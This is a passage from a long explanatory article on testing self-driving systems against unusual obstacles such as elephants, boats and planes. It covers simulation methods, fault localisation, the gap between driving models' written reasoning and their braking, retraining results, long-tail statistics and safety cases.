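The tester also gives up control of the elephant's movement. The elephant might stand still, walk along the lane or step across the line, and the car should respond differently to each. The tester therefore cannot decide the correct response before the run, and the elephant may behave differently in the next one.

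One remedy is to estimate the elephant's position from the generated frames. With a focal length of 1,600 pixels, a 3-metre elephant should be 160 pixels tall at 30 metres and 320 pixels tall at 15 metres. If the position of its feet in the frame puts it 15 metres away but it is only 280 pixels tall, its height has shrunk to about 2.6 metres during the run, and the tester should discard the scene. As with edited images, the estimated position is approximate, so the tester can confirm an obvious collision but not a near miss.

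Generated lidar would give the distance more directly. But the same model generates both the camera image and the lidar points, and if they disagree, testers have no real elephant to check them against.

The tester could instead assign the elephant a bounding box and move the box along a chosen path. NVIDIA labelled vehicles, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users in its training data, so OmniDreams was probably trained on few examples of elephants in bounding boxes. OmniDreams might gradually turn the elephant into a truck.

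A safer approach is to draw a 3D model at a known position and let the world model make the picture realistic. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* does this with recorded video. The software renders the object for every camera and gives the world model the object's image and outline, along with the background's depth, surface directions and edges. The researchers trained detectors on the finished videos. For a closed-loop test, the software would have to repeat the process each time the car moved.

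NVIDIA has trained a version of OmniDreams to repair images from reconstructed streets, so a tester could combine the two methods. The tester could insert the elephant into a reconstructed street, where its position is known, and use OmniDreams to repair the images when the car leaves the recorded route. A network trained to remove visual faults may treat an unfamiliar object as a fault, so the tester would need to check the elephant's outline here too.

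Exact positions matter less when the elephant is harmless and well outside the test car's lane. The tester mainly needs the car's speed and path to count false reactions, and the simulator always records both.

### Do the results hold outside the simulator?

NVIDIA checked OmniDreams against NuRec, its simulator based on Gaussian splatting. Four driving models each drove through 501 recorded scenes in both simulators, for up to 20 seconds per scene. The models ranked in the same order in both simulators when scored on collisions and departures from the road. A model built from OmniDreams did best, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, then two, then one.

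This is weaker evidence than *NVIDIA OmniDreams* claims when it calls the result direct evidence that the simulator is a faithful proxy for the real world. Three of the four competitors are the same model with fewer and fewer cameras, so both simulators were likely to rank those three in the same order. Assuming that order, only the fourth model's place is in doubt, and two simulators that placed it at random would agree one time in four. The fourth model might also have an advantage with images from OmniDreams, although it came first in NuRec too.

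NuRec is also a simulator, so agreement with it is only indirect evidence about real driving. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good stand-in because its images are close to the original recording near the recorded path, and the test counted incidents only within 4 metres of that path. The test would therefore not count a crash by a car that had swerved across two lanes to avoid an elephant.

Most importantly, the scenes came from real drives and had maps made for them, so the result gives little reason to trust a scene with an invented elephant, which has no original recording to compare it with and may have no bounding box.

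*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks a generative simulator more directly, by giving a driving model real frames and the simulator's versions of the same frames, then comparing the model's plans. Four seconds into the plans, the car's positions differed by a median of 15 cm, and the decision to go or stop matched in 99% of frames. When the simulated car followed the recorded human path, it completed all 90 test events, so the simulator was not making them impossible.

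Even 1% disagreement can matter over a whole run. If the model makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, it makes about 38 in 20 seconds. If the disagreements are spread at random, about a third of 20-second runs would contain at least one.

A tester could run the same check with a boat on a trailer, which probably appears in some recordings. If the model plans similarly for the real boat and the generated one, the tester has some reason to trust the simulator with large, unusual objects. This would still be little evidence that the simulator works for elephants, because they move by themselves.

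The movement of unusual objects is harder to check. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests whether world models can predict what would have happened if the ego vehicle had driven differently. Its 186 cases all involve a vehicle that brakes, cuts in or pulls out of a side street. The researchers also collected ten cases with pedestrians but left them out of the results because there were too few. A world model could therefore do well on this benchmark and still generate an elephant that moves impossibly fast or a tumbleweed that moves as if it were heavy.

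### Comparing the four ways to stage the test

Computing time may decide which method is practical. Testing each of the 288 placements suggested earlier three times with the object and three times without it takes 1,728 runs per object. On a single NVIDIA GB300 processor, OmniDreams needs about 50 seconds to generate 20 seconds of video from four cameras. Generating video for 1,728 runs of that length would take about a day, not counting the time the driving model needs.

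It makes sense to run the full set in a game engine, then repeat the failures and a sample of the passes in a reconstructed street. A world model is most useful for wide swerves and for objects that are hard to model in 3D, such as a tumbleweed that bends as it rolls.

| | Game engine | Edited recording | Reconstruction | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Artificial images | Real images apart from the object | High near the recorded path, lower away from it | High at first, lower in long runs |
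| **Control** | Exact position and movement | Exact with a 3D model, approximate with an image-editing model; the car's path is fixed | Exact position; movement may need a skeleton | Approximate for an object without a box |
| **Ground truth** | Known position | Known with a 3D model, otherwise estimated | Known position | Estimated unless the object has a box or a 3D model |
| **Sensors** | Camera and simplified lidar | Camera; lidar needs extra work | Camera, and lidar with suitable software | Camera; also lidar in Waymo's model |
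| **Cost** | Low per run, after importing the object | Low, but open-loop only | Moderate; every street needs its own reconstruction | High computing cost for every run |

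## Finding the cause of a failure and correcting it

A failed run shows that the car hit an elephant, or stopped for it needlessly, but not why. The fault can lie anywhere between the sensors and the brakes, and the right fix depends on where it is. For example, if the elephant is visible in the camera images but the planning software does not use that information, better cameras will not help.

To locate the fault, an engineer can follow the elephant through the system and see where it goes missing. Suppose the car hits an elephant that stepped out early enough for it to stop:

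| Fault | What the engineer finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | No lidar points on the elephant and no usable image of it | A black car in the rain that reflected too little light for the lidar |
| Sensed but not detected | Points and pixels on the elephant, but no box around it | TransFuser++ drew no boxes around large obstacles in its lidar data |
| Detected but misjudged | A box with the wrong size, position, speed or predicted path | Uber's system in Tempe mostly predicted that the woman would stay where she was |
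| Understood but not acted on | A correct box and prediction, or a correct description in words, and a path that still hits the elephant | PlanT 2.0 received the true positions of obstacles and drove into them |

The engineer should first check that the scene was set up correctly. A missing collision shape can look like a sensor failure, and no planner can avoid an elephant that steps out when the car is too close to stop or swerve.

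### Confirming the fault

A system can have several faults at once, so the first one the engineer finds may not have caused the crash. The way to check is to replace part of the system's output with the truth and run the scene again:

1. Give the system correct boxes and speeds for everything around the car. If it now stops in time, the fault was in sensing or detection.
2. If it still crashes, also give it the elephant's true future path. If that helps, the fault was in prediction.
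3. If it crashes even then, the fault is in planning or control.

The same steps work for a car that stops beside a harmless elephant. The detector may have drawn too large a box around the elephant, the car may have wrongly predicted that the elephant would cross the lane line, or the planner may brake for anything large even when the prediction is right.

An end-to-end model may have no boxes to replace. The engineer can instead train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal data to distinguish scenes with the elephant from the same scenes without it. If the probe fails, the internal data probably does not contain information about the elephant. If it succeeds, the data contains that information, although the model may not use it.

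Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, used a probe on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They placed obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car in CARLA and ran each scene again without the obstacle. Given one scene of each kind, the probe would pick the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. Yet 58% of the model's plans ran into the obstacle, including some in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

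For the adjacent-lane test, the probe should have the harder task of distinguishing elephants in the ego lane from elephants beside it, because a model could detect the animal without representing which lane it is in.

### Recognising an object without braking for it

General-purpose models trained on images and text can sometimes detect that a strange object is in the way. Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*, inserted animals, objects and landing planes into reconstructed streets and asked six such models whether the car could keep moving in its lane. The three large models, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3, answered correctly 70% to 80% of the time when the obstacle was an animal or object. All six models scored between 50% and 70% when it was a landing plane.

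These scores are less impressive than they look. The three small models scored only 20% to 27% on yes-or-no questions about animals and objects, far worse than guessing. They may have given nearly the same answer every time, as they did when asked whether the car was moving forwards or backwards. If so, a model that always gave the opposite answer would have scored 73% to 80%, about as well as the large models. When Sreeram and colleagues asked the models to choose the best path around obstacles, none chose correctly more than 45% of the time.

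A driving model has to recognize an object and then plan a path that accounts for it. The two Alpamayo models write a short piece of reasoning before each plan, so a tester can compare the reasoning with the plan. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into the road ahead, the reasoning changed in most scenes to an instruction to slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but most of the plans still ended in a collision.

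Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted stationary car as stationary in only 33% of scenes, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 mostly gave an instruction to keep its distance from the car, as if the car were moving. Training on examples of stopped cars might correct this misjudgement. The pedestrian scenes need a different correction, because there the model already recognises the hazard but doesn't brake hard enough.

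The two models also differed in how much they braked. They recognised a pedestrian standing in the lane about equally often, in 60% and 56% of scenes. But at the end of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5's speed was on average 13.0 km/h lower than in its plan for the empty road, while Alpamayo 2's was only 7.7 km/h lower.

### Swapping the written reasoning

Does the text affect the path at all? Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by saving the reasoning for each scene with and without the inserted object, then exchanging the two texts. This gives four combinations:

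| Camera images | Written reasoning | What the plan reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Written for the clear road | Normal driving |
| Clear road | Yield to the pedestrian | The effect of the text alone |
| Pedestrian ahead | Written for the clear road | The effect of the images alone |
| Pedestrian ahead | Yield to the pedestrian | The two effects together |

With two seconds of warning, most of the safety improvement came from the images. The matching text also made plans safer once the pedestrian was visible, but it had much less influence.

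The researchers also replaced the text with fixed sentences. An order to immediately come to a full stop raised the share of collision-free plans from Alpamayo 1.5 by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still led to a collision. With Alpamayo 2, no fixed sentence changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

Other experiments found a similarly weak link between a model's reasoning and its path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the decision in the reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". This moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rephrasing did, or about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's path changed more when they deleted the text or replaced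 it with meaningless filler than when they changed its meaning.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker effect. Orders to brake, turn or accelerate in the same scene produced nearly identical paths when the model also had camera images or a record of its recent movement. The studies used different scenes and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Even a small change in path can matter if it makes the car stop just short of a pedestrian instead of touching them.

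Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1.5's text gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202. This result needs more caution, because a car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were full turns, where a match is much easier.

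Model design is part of the explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features, partly because detailed written reasoning is too slow for driving. This separation cannot fully explain the Alpamayo results, because the part of those models that generates the path receives the text.

### What the path depends on instead

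In Alpamayo 1.5, how far the car plans to travel depends mostly on its recent movement. When Cercola and colleagues removed the record of this movement, the planned distance changed roughly ten times as much as when they blanked the cameras. A model could easily learn this shortcut from ordinary recordings, because a car's speed over the next few seconds is usually close to its current speed.

They also turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

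To see whether the model brakes harder with each new plan, Cercola and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in reconstructed streets with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. Frontal collisions occurred in about one in four runs without the vehicle and about four in five with it. Braking at 1.4 m/s² or less would have been enough to avoid a collision when the model made the relevant plans.

In a second test, a car that was already in the recording stopped ahead of the ego vehicle. In the 24 scenes where avoiding it required braking, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13. These collisions also make it unlikely that the model failed only because inserted vehicles look artificial.

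More training on ordinary driving may make the problem worse. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h and with two seconds of warning. Its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. But seeing a stationary car raised the share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. The model also received a new path generator in the second stage, which may explain part of the first drop.

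### Detecting occupied space

If the sensors register the elephant but the detector does not, the system needs a detector that does not depend on a list of object classes. Such a detector divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which ones contain something solid. The planner can then avoid the occupied cells, whether they contain a truck, an elephant or a boat.

This also solves the problem that a box fits an airplane poorly. The cells follow the shape of the wings and fuselage and leave the space under a high wing free.

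Greater precision requires more computing power, however. An area 80 metres long and 80 metres wide, covered to a height of 4 metres, contains 3.2 million cells if each is 20 cm across. Halving the cell size to 10 cm gives eight times as many, 25.6 million. With 40 cm cells, the detector would need less computing power, but it could not reliably tell a wingtip 25 cm inside the ego lane from one outside it.

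A second drawback is that the system cannot tell from an occupied cell what the object will do. A standing elephant and a parked truck may fill similar cells, but only the elephant may walk into the lane. The system can estimate how fast the contents of each cell are moving, but that helps only after the elephant starts moving. It therefore makes sense to run an occupied-space detector alongside an ordinary one and use the object's class when the ordinary detector provides one.

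Steam, exhaust or a drifting plastic bag may also cause cells to be marked as occupied, which can make the car react unnecessarily. A network that estimates occupied space from camera images has also learned from examples, so an unfamiliar shape can still mislead it. Lidar points are more direct evidence, if the beams hit the object.

### Alarms, fallbacks and rules

A system can also raise an alarm when its score for unknown objects crosses a threshold, and switch to a fallback such as slowing down or stopping. This can help even when the system cannot identify the object, but every false alarm slows or stops the car unnecessarily.

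Cercola and colleagues measured this trade-off with three ways to decide when Alpamayo 1.5 should brake:

| Trigger | Hazards caught | Ordinary scenes in which it would stop the car |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that uses the model's visual data | 71% | 11% |
| The model's written reasoning | 55% | 15% |
| Either of the two | 87% | 18% |

Adding the written reasoning to the visual detector catches more hazards, but hazards are rare on real roads. Suppose a car passes through 1,000 ordinary scenes for every blocked lane. The written reasoning would then cause 70 more needless stops per blocked lane and catch another 16% of the blocked lanes, which is about 440 needless stops for each additional hazard caught. With a stronger visual detector, the written reasoning raised the share of hazards caught by only 0.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points.

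A milder fallback is to slow down instead of stopping. Slowing from 40 to 25 km/h for 60 metres adds about 3 seconds to the trip, which passengers will tolerate more often than a full stop. The system can also limit the alarm to objects that could reach the car's lane before the car has passed. An elephant 1 metre from the lane line would trigger the alarm, but one in a field 30 metres away would not.

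Stopping is not always safe either. A car that stops because it cannot interpret an approaching train may be standing on the track.

Simple common-sense rules can catch some of the detector's errors. For example, buildings do not stand in traffic lanes, so a "building" detected where the map shows a lane is probably something else, such as the overturned bus described earlier. Large objects do not vanish, so if an object's box disappears for a few frames with nothing blocking the view, the system should keep the box for a moment.

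Such rules need careful wording because strange objects are the most likely to violate them. A rule that airplanes do not belong on highways would delete a correct detection of an airplane that had made an emergency landing. It is safer if a rule can only add caution, for instance by relabelling the building as an unknown obstacle, and can never remove an object from the scene.

For models that write out their reasoning, another check is whether the text matches the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor this while the car is driving. If the model writes "stop for the elephant" but plans to continue at 40 km/h, the mismatch could trigger the fallback. But the monitor would not help if the model missed the elephant, because a description of an empty road would match a path straight ahead.

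### Adding the missing braking to a finished model

An alarm that overrides the model has to supply its own braking. Cercola and colleagues instead changed how Alpamayo 1.5 generates its path, without retraining it. The model starts with random numbers and turns them into a path in small steps. They added a term to each step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t \, v(x_k) - \eta_k \nabla E(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the unfinished path after $k$ steps, and $\Delta t \, v(x_k)$ is the change the model would normally make. $E$ is a penalty that is high mainly when the path continues past a safe stopping point in front of the obstacle. The gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction where the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it shortens the path. $\eta_k$ is the strength of the correction.

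With the obstacle's exact position and size, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures at those sites occurred with the obstacle 8 metres ahead, where some obstacles left too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero. Because the unchanged network could produce these safe stops, an inability to brake cannot explain its original failures.

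The calculation added only 3.8 milliseconds to each plan, but the driving became very cautious. In the typical run across the 24 closed-loop scenes, the two cars stayed at least 18 metres apart.

A real car does not receive the exact position of every obstacle, so Cercola and colleagues trained small networks to estimate it from the model's visual data. At new sites in CARLA, the best version reduced the share of plans that hit the obstacle from 65% to 12%, compared with 6% when using the exact position. This version did not shorten plans on empty roads.

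The version trained in CARLA did not work in the reconstructed streets. After retraining on images of those streets, it could detect vehicles again but had trouble telling a stopped car blocking the lane from a moving car ahead. The comparison scenes in CARLA were empty, so the results do not show how often the method would stop a car for an elephant that stays in the adjacent lane.

### Rewarding reasoning that fits the path

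Developers can also train a model so that its reasoning and path agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes a network called Pinocchio that checks the links between the camera image, written description, stated reason, decision and path. During training, a driving model received a reward for passing these checks and for staying close to the human driver's path.

On recordings from Germany, which were not used in training, 61% of the model's outputs passed all the checks, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its path. However, the first model's average distance from the human driver's path was about 4% greater.

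The benefit for unusual hazards is less certain. In the 66 scenes with inserted hazards, the new model planned an appropriate path in 32%, compared with 15% for Alpamayo 1.5. Its reasoning and path both responded properly and agreed with each other in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo, or about five scenes against three. Another AI model judged the responses, which adds to the uncertainty.

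The new model's path responded to the hazard in 32% of scenes, and its reasoning did so in 18%. A written explanation can therefore also miss a hazard that the path avoids. But some of these paths may have been reactions to the editing rather than the hazard, since none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training.

### Retraining with inserted objects

Theodoridis and colleagues took a more direct approach and taught ReCogDrive to brake. They started with the version trained only to imitate human drivers and first considered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several plans for a scene and learns from those that score above average. This cannot work if none of the plans includes braking. Even with 32 attempts per scene, the model could have learned a safe plan from only 1.3% of the scenes.

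They therefore wrote the correct answers themselves. For each scene with an object in the way, they kept the human driver's path but changed the speed so that the car braked steadily and stopped 1 metre short of the object. If that required braking harder than 8 m/s², the target was to brake at 8 m/s² and hit the object at a lower speed.

The training data had three equal parts:

| Scenes | Number in each round | Correct answer |
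|---|---|---|
| Object inserted in the car's path | 11,742 | Brake |
| Object inserted beside the path | 11,742 | Drive as the human did |
| Original recording | 11,742 | Drive as the human did |

In the harmless insertions, the object is in the adjacent lane. Without these examples, every inserted object would have been in the car's way, and the model could have learned to brake for any editing artefact, wherever the object stood.

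With equal numbers of dangerous and harmless insertions, a model can't tell whether to brake just from the presence of an inserted object. If 90% of the insertions had been dangerous, a model that braked for all of them would have been right 90% of the time. With an even split, it would be right only half the time, and to do better it would have to learn where the object is.

The researchers retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that generates the path and left the part that interprets images unchanged. Training took three rounds and just 276 updates. The results, averaged over the four warning times, were as follows:

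| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans from seeing the inserted object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| The same gain with animals, which were absent from the retraining | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans with a real stationary vehicle ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The images of real vehicles contained no inserted objects, so the model cannot have been braking only in response to signs of editing. The gain with animals suggests that the unchanged part of the model could already detect that something was in the way, and that the model mainly needed to learn to brake for it.

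The correction did little harm to ordinary driving. The model made slightly less progress along the road, and in 0.9% of the original test scenes its plan was at least 20% shorter than before. It never braked harder than 4.5 m/s² in those scenes.

But the correction is far from complete. The gain was 41.4 points from near zero, so more than half of the plans were probably still unsafe, although braking could have prevented about 94% of the collisions. The tests were also open-loop.

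Theodoridis and colleagues trained with harmless insertions but do not report how often the retrained model brakes for new ones, which would be the most useful result for an elephant beside the lane. The model could also rely partly on the direction an object faces instead of its position. In the training scenes, the harmless cars always faced the opposite way from the dangerous ones, and the harmless walking pedestrians walked along the road instead of across it. Using the same headings in both sets would remove this cue.

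### Retesting with objects held back

To check that a corrected system has not just memorised the failed scenes, the engineer needs objects and positions that played no part in the correction. Suppose a developer retrains a car with elephants and boats placed 1 metre outside the ego lane and 1 metre inside it. Four kinds of scenes then help to show what the car has learned:

| | Positions used in retraining | New positions, such as 25 cm inside the lane |
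|---|---|---|
| **Elephant and boat** | Whether the retraining worked at all | Whether the car has learned where the lane ends |
| **Delivery robot** | Whether the response extends to other objects | Whether it extends to both at once |

If the car fails only the scenes with the robot, it has probably learned to respond to elephants and boats in particular. If it fails only at the new positions, it may have memorised the two distances.

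It is best to hold back a whole type of object from retraining and use it for testing. The retraining experiment did this with animals, since ReCogDrive's retraining covered braking only for people and cars. The main test used new streets but the same 3D models of people and cars as the retraining, so part of the 41.4-point gain may depend on familiar models. The five animals were no more than 2.1 metres tall and all stood sideways in the car's path, so an elephant facing the car would be a further test.

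Some locations also need to be kept out of development and saved for testing. Cercola and colleagues compared two networks that estimated an obstacle's position from the same camera. At the sites used in development, 13% of plans ran into the obstacle with the simpler network and 16% with the other. At new sites, the rates were 29% with the simpler network and 12% with the other. A developer who looked only at collisions at the familiar sites would have chosen the network that did much worse at new ones.

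A held-back object is a useful test only until the developers act on its results. If they see the car fail with the robot and adjust the system until it passes, the robot has become part of the training. They can keep other objects available for testing by setting aside several types and using one at a time, with a separate team holding at least one until the system is finished.

Each retest should include the harmless version of every scene and compare the results before and after the correction, scene by scene. Suppose a car passed 60 of 100 dangerous scenes and 95 of 100 harmless ones before the correction, and passes 85 and 80 after it. The total has risen from 155 to 165, but the car now fails 20 harmless scenes instead of 5. The developer may still accept the change, for example if the new failures are brief slowdowns rather than sudden stops in traffic.

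## What a passed test shows about safety on the road

Even if the corrected car passes every scene, harmless or dangerous, for all five objects, it might still drive into a grand piano, because roads can contain far more kinds of odd object than anyone can test.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this long-tail argument for years. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post on his blog, Safe Autonomy, he warned that developers may never reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. The "tail" is the part of a frequency graph that holds the rare events. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman explains that each of these events is unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

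### How long the surprises last

If there were 1,000 kinds of odd object and a car met each kind once in a billion miles, it would meet some odd object once every million miles. The airplane, boat, elephant, robot and train would account for only 0.5% of these encounters, so a car that had learned nothing general could pass all five tests and fail with the other 995 kinds.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has reported a pace of over 4 million miles a week, so on these assumed numbers its cars would meet about four odd objects a week. Whether the company could deal with them one kind at a time depends on how many kinds there are. The table shows the share of kinds that a fleet would have met at least once:

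| Miles driven | 1,000 kinds, each met once per billion miles | 100,000 kinds, each met once per 100 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 95% | 3% |

The fleet meets odd objects equally often whether there are 1,000 kinds or 100,000. With 1,000 kinds, fixing each one after the first encounter eventually works, although it would take about 3 billion miles, or more than 14 years at 4 million miles a week. With 100,000 kinds, 97% of encounters after those 14 years would still involve something new to the fleet. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, but Koopman suspects that there may be too many kinds of rare events for developers ever to catch enough of them.

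The fixes may not work either. Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end models because engineers can't easily tell which training data would change it.

Many surprises also involve no strange object. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and drive on when the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. All of these objects are familiar, so a car could pass a test with an elephant and still get this wrong.

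### When five passes count for more

Passing a test with five objects is better evidence of safety on the road if the car has learned a rule that applies to all objects, such as keeping out of occupied space. A tester can look for signs that the car has learned such a rule.

If a tester draws five kinds of object at random from a long list and the car passes with all of them, it could still fail with up to 45% of the kinds on the list, at 95% confidence. With 59 random kinds and no failures, the limit falls below 5%. Even the 45% limit does not apply to the five objects here, because they are not a random sample. Each breaks a different assumption, so they are useful for finding faults but poor for estimating how many remain.

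A random draw also covers only what is on the list, and people write lists from what they can imagine. It helps if outsiders who know nothing about the car's training write the list.

The pattern of the car's responses can be more informative than the number of passes. A tester could place a boat, a piano and a wingless airplane at various distances from the lane line and note where the car first slows down or moves over. If this happens at about the same distance for all three, the car is probably responding to the gap between the object and the lane. If the car reacts to the boat at a metre but to the piano only at 10 centimetres, the kind of object matters more than it should. Objects that cannot move are best for this comparison, since a car has good reason to leave more room for an elephant, which might move.

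In a modular system, engineers can also change an object's label without moving its bounding box. If relabeling a stationary "boat" as "unknown object" barely changes the planned path, the planner relies mainly on position. Uber's system in Tempe would have failed this check because its predictions depended heavily on the label.

What a driving model learns can carry over, at least in part, to new objects. Retraining ReCogDrive with people and cars also made its plans safer around animals, but the gain was only about two-thirds as large.

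A car can sometimes be safe without a general rule if it detects that it needs help. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to provide that help, and Koopman considers them essential to safety. But he points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not request help when it needs it. Even if it does, the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. That is soon enough if the car has stopped in front of an airplane wing, but much too late if an elephant steps out three seconds ahead. A tester should therefore record whether and when the car requested help.

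### What fleet mileage can add

A company might argue that its cars have already met plenty of odd objects on real roads without trouble. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles and meets an odd object once every 10 million miles. The encounter rate is an assumption, since no public count exists. The fleet has then had 20 encounters. If none ended in failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence satisfies:

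$$(1 - p)^{20} = 0.05$$

This gives a $p$ of about 14%, so the car might still fail in one encounter out of seven. With Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the same assumption gives 27 encounters and a limit of 10.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 encounters without a failure, or about 3 billion miles.

The limit also depends on what happened in those encounters. If the object stood harmlessly beside the lane in 18 of the 20, only the other two tested whether the car would brake, and two successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%. Simulated tests can produce hundreds of dangerous encounters in a day, but the evidence is only as good as the simulation.

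Earlier miles may not count in full. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) noted that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If an update three months ago changed how the car detects objects, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week has covered 52 million miles since then. At the assumed rate, it would have had five encounters, which gives a limit of 45%.

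Even much more common events take many miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to provide clear statistical evidence of their safety, because deaths and injuries are rare per mile (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*). The US had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than this average.

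Waymo has strong evidence about injuries overall. By its own analysis of crash reports, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But a low average doesn't rule out a complete inability to handle odd objects. If all 27 assumed encounters had ended in additional injury crashes, the rate would be about 0.77, still 80% below the human rate.

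Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its system is ready, and it treats the crash data as a check afterward.

### Should ordinary hazards come first?

The same calculation supports an argument against spending much effort on tests with odd objects such as elephants. Even in that extreme case, odd objects would have caused 27 injury crashes, while Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841. Elephants also play little part in US traffic deaths, which totaled 39,254 in 2024.

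The best-known failures of robotaxis also mostly involve ordinary things. Tech Brew notes that many reported mishaps, such as those with school buses, are too common to count as edge cases. Waymo's recall in June 2026 concerned construction zones. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that even relatively well-known situations can be complex for these cars. But he also thinks a car needs some ability to handle things it has never seen.

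Andreas Geiger, one of the researchers behind Fail2Drive, argues that developers train and evaluate most models on the same kinds of scenario. In a post quoted by Landymore, he wrote that what looks like strong performance "may just be strong memorization". An absurd object can expose this because the model is unlikely to have memorised a response to it. May Mobility's Ed Olson makes the related point that a 16-year-old who has just learned to drive has seen very little but can reason through a new situation.

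Koopman objects to companies using the term "edge case" as an excuse. In his view, it matters whether the training covered a situation, not whether people find it rare, and a rare event that could kill someone still needs a safe response.

Much of the disagreement is about how often cars fail with each kind of hazard. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a construction zone every 1,000 miles and mishandles one in 10,000, which is one failure every 10 million miles. If it also meets an odd object every million miles and mishandles one in five, odd objects cause a failure every 5 million miles. They are 1,000 times rarer than construction zones but cause twice as many failures. If the car mishandled only one odd object in 100, they would cause a tenth as many failures as construction zones. Developers can't settle the question without testing odd objects.

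Public crash data does not show how safely self-driving cars handle unusual objects either. Waymo sorts crashes by type, such as pedestrian or front-to-rear, and has no category for unusual objects. Collisions with an object and no other road user would mostly count as single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries, compared with the 72 expected of human drivers.

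Front-to-rear crashes accounted for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 in all, and fell by only 48% compared with human drivers. Some may have followed needless braking by the Waymo car, but the published table doesn't show which vehicle hit the other or why. That possibility is another reason to keep the harmless scenes in the test.

PlanT 2.0's failure at the construction site without cones showed that tests can also expose memorisation without exotic objects. Most of the models in ReactBench-AD still drove into pedestrians, and the developer of such a model should fix that before testing it with elephants. Once a system handles ordinary hazards reliably, repeating them finds few new faults, and unfamiliar objects become a better use of testing time. Replacing a truck with an elephant in an existing simulated scene also takes little work.

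Koopman (2024) suggests that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. A car that hit a stationary elephant would fail that standard, however good the fleet's overall record. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, also argue that being safer than a human driver on average is not enough, partly because a lower total risk can hide a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

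### The test in a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. "The car is safe around unfamiliar objects" is too broad for any test to support, but the following claims are narrow enough:

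| Claim | Evidence from the test | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids unfamiliar objects that enter its lane when it has room to stop | Pass rate in dangerous scenes, using kinds held back from training | Failures with new kinds |
| It does not brake hard or swerve for unfamiliar objects beside its lane | False reaction rate in harmless scenes | Rear-end crashes after sudden stops on real roads |
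| Its response depends on the space an object takes up | Similar responses to different stationary objects at the same gap | A new path when only the label changes |
| The simulated results apply to the real car | Matching results on a test track, for example with a boat on a trailer | Sensor data that differs from the simulator's |

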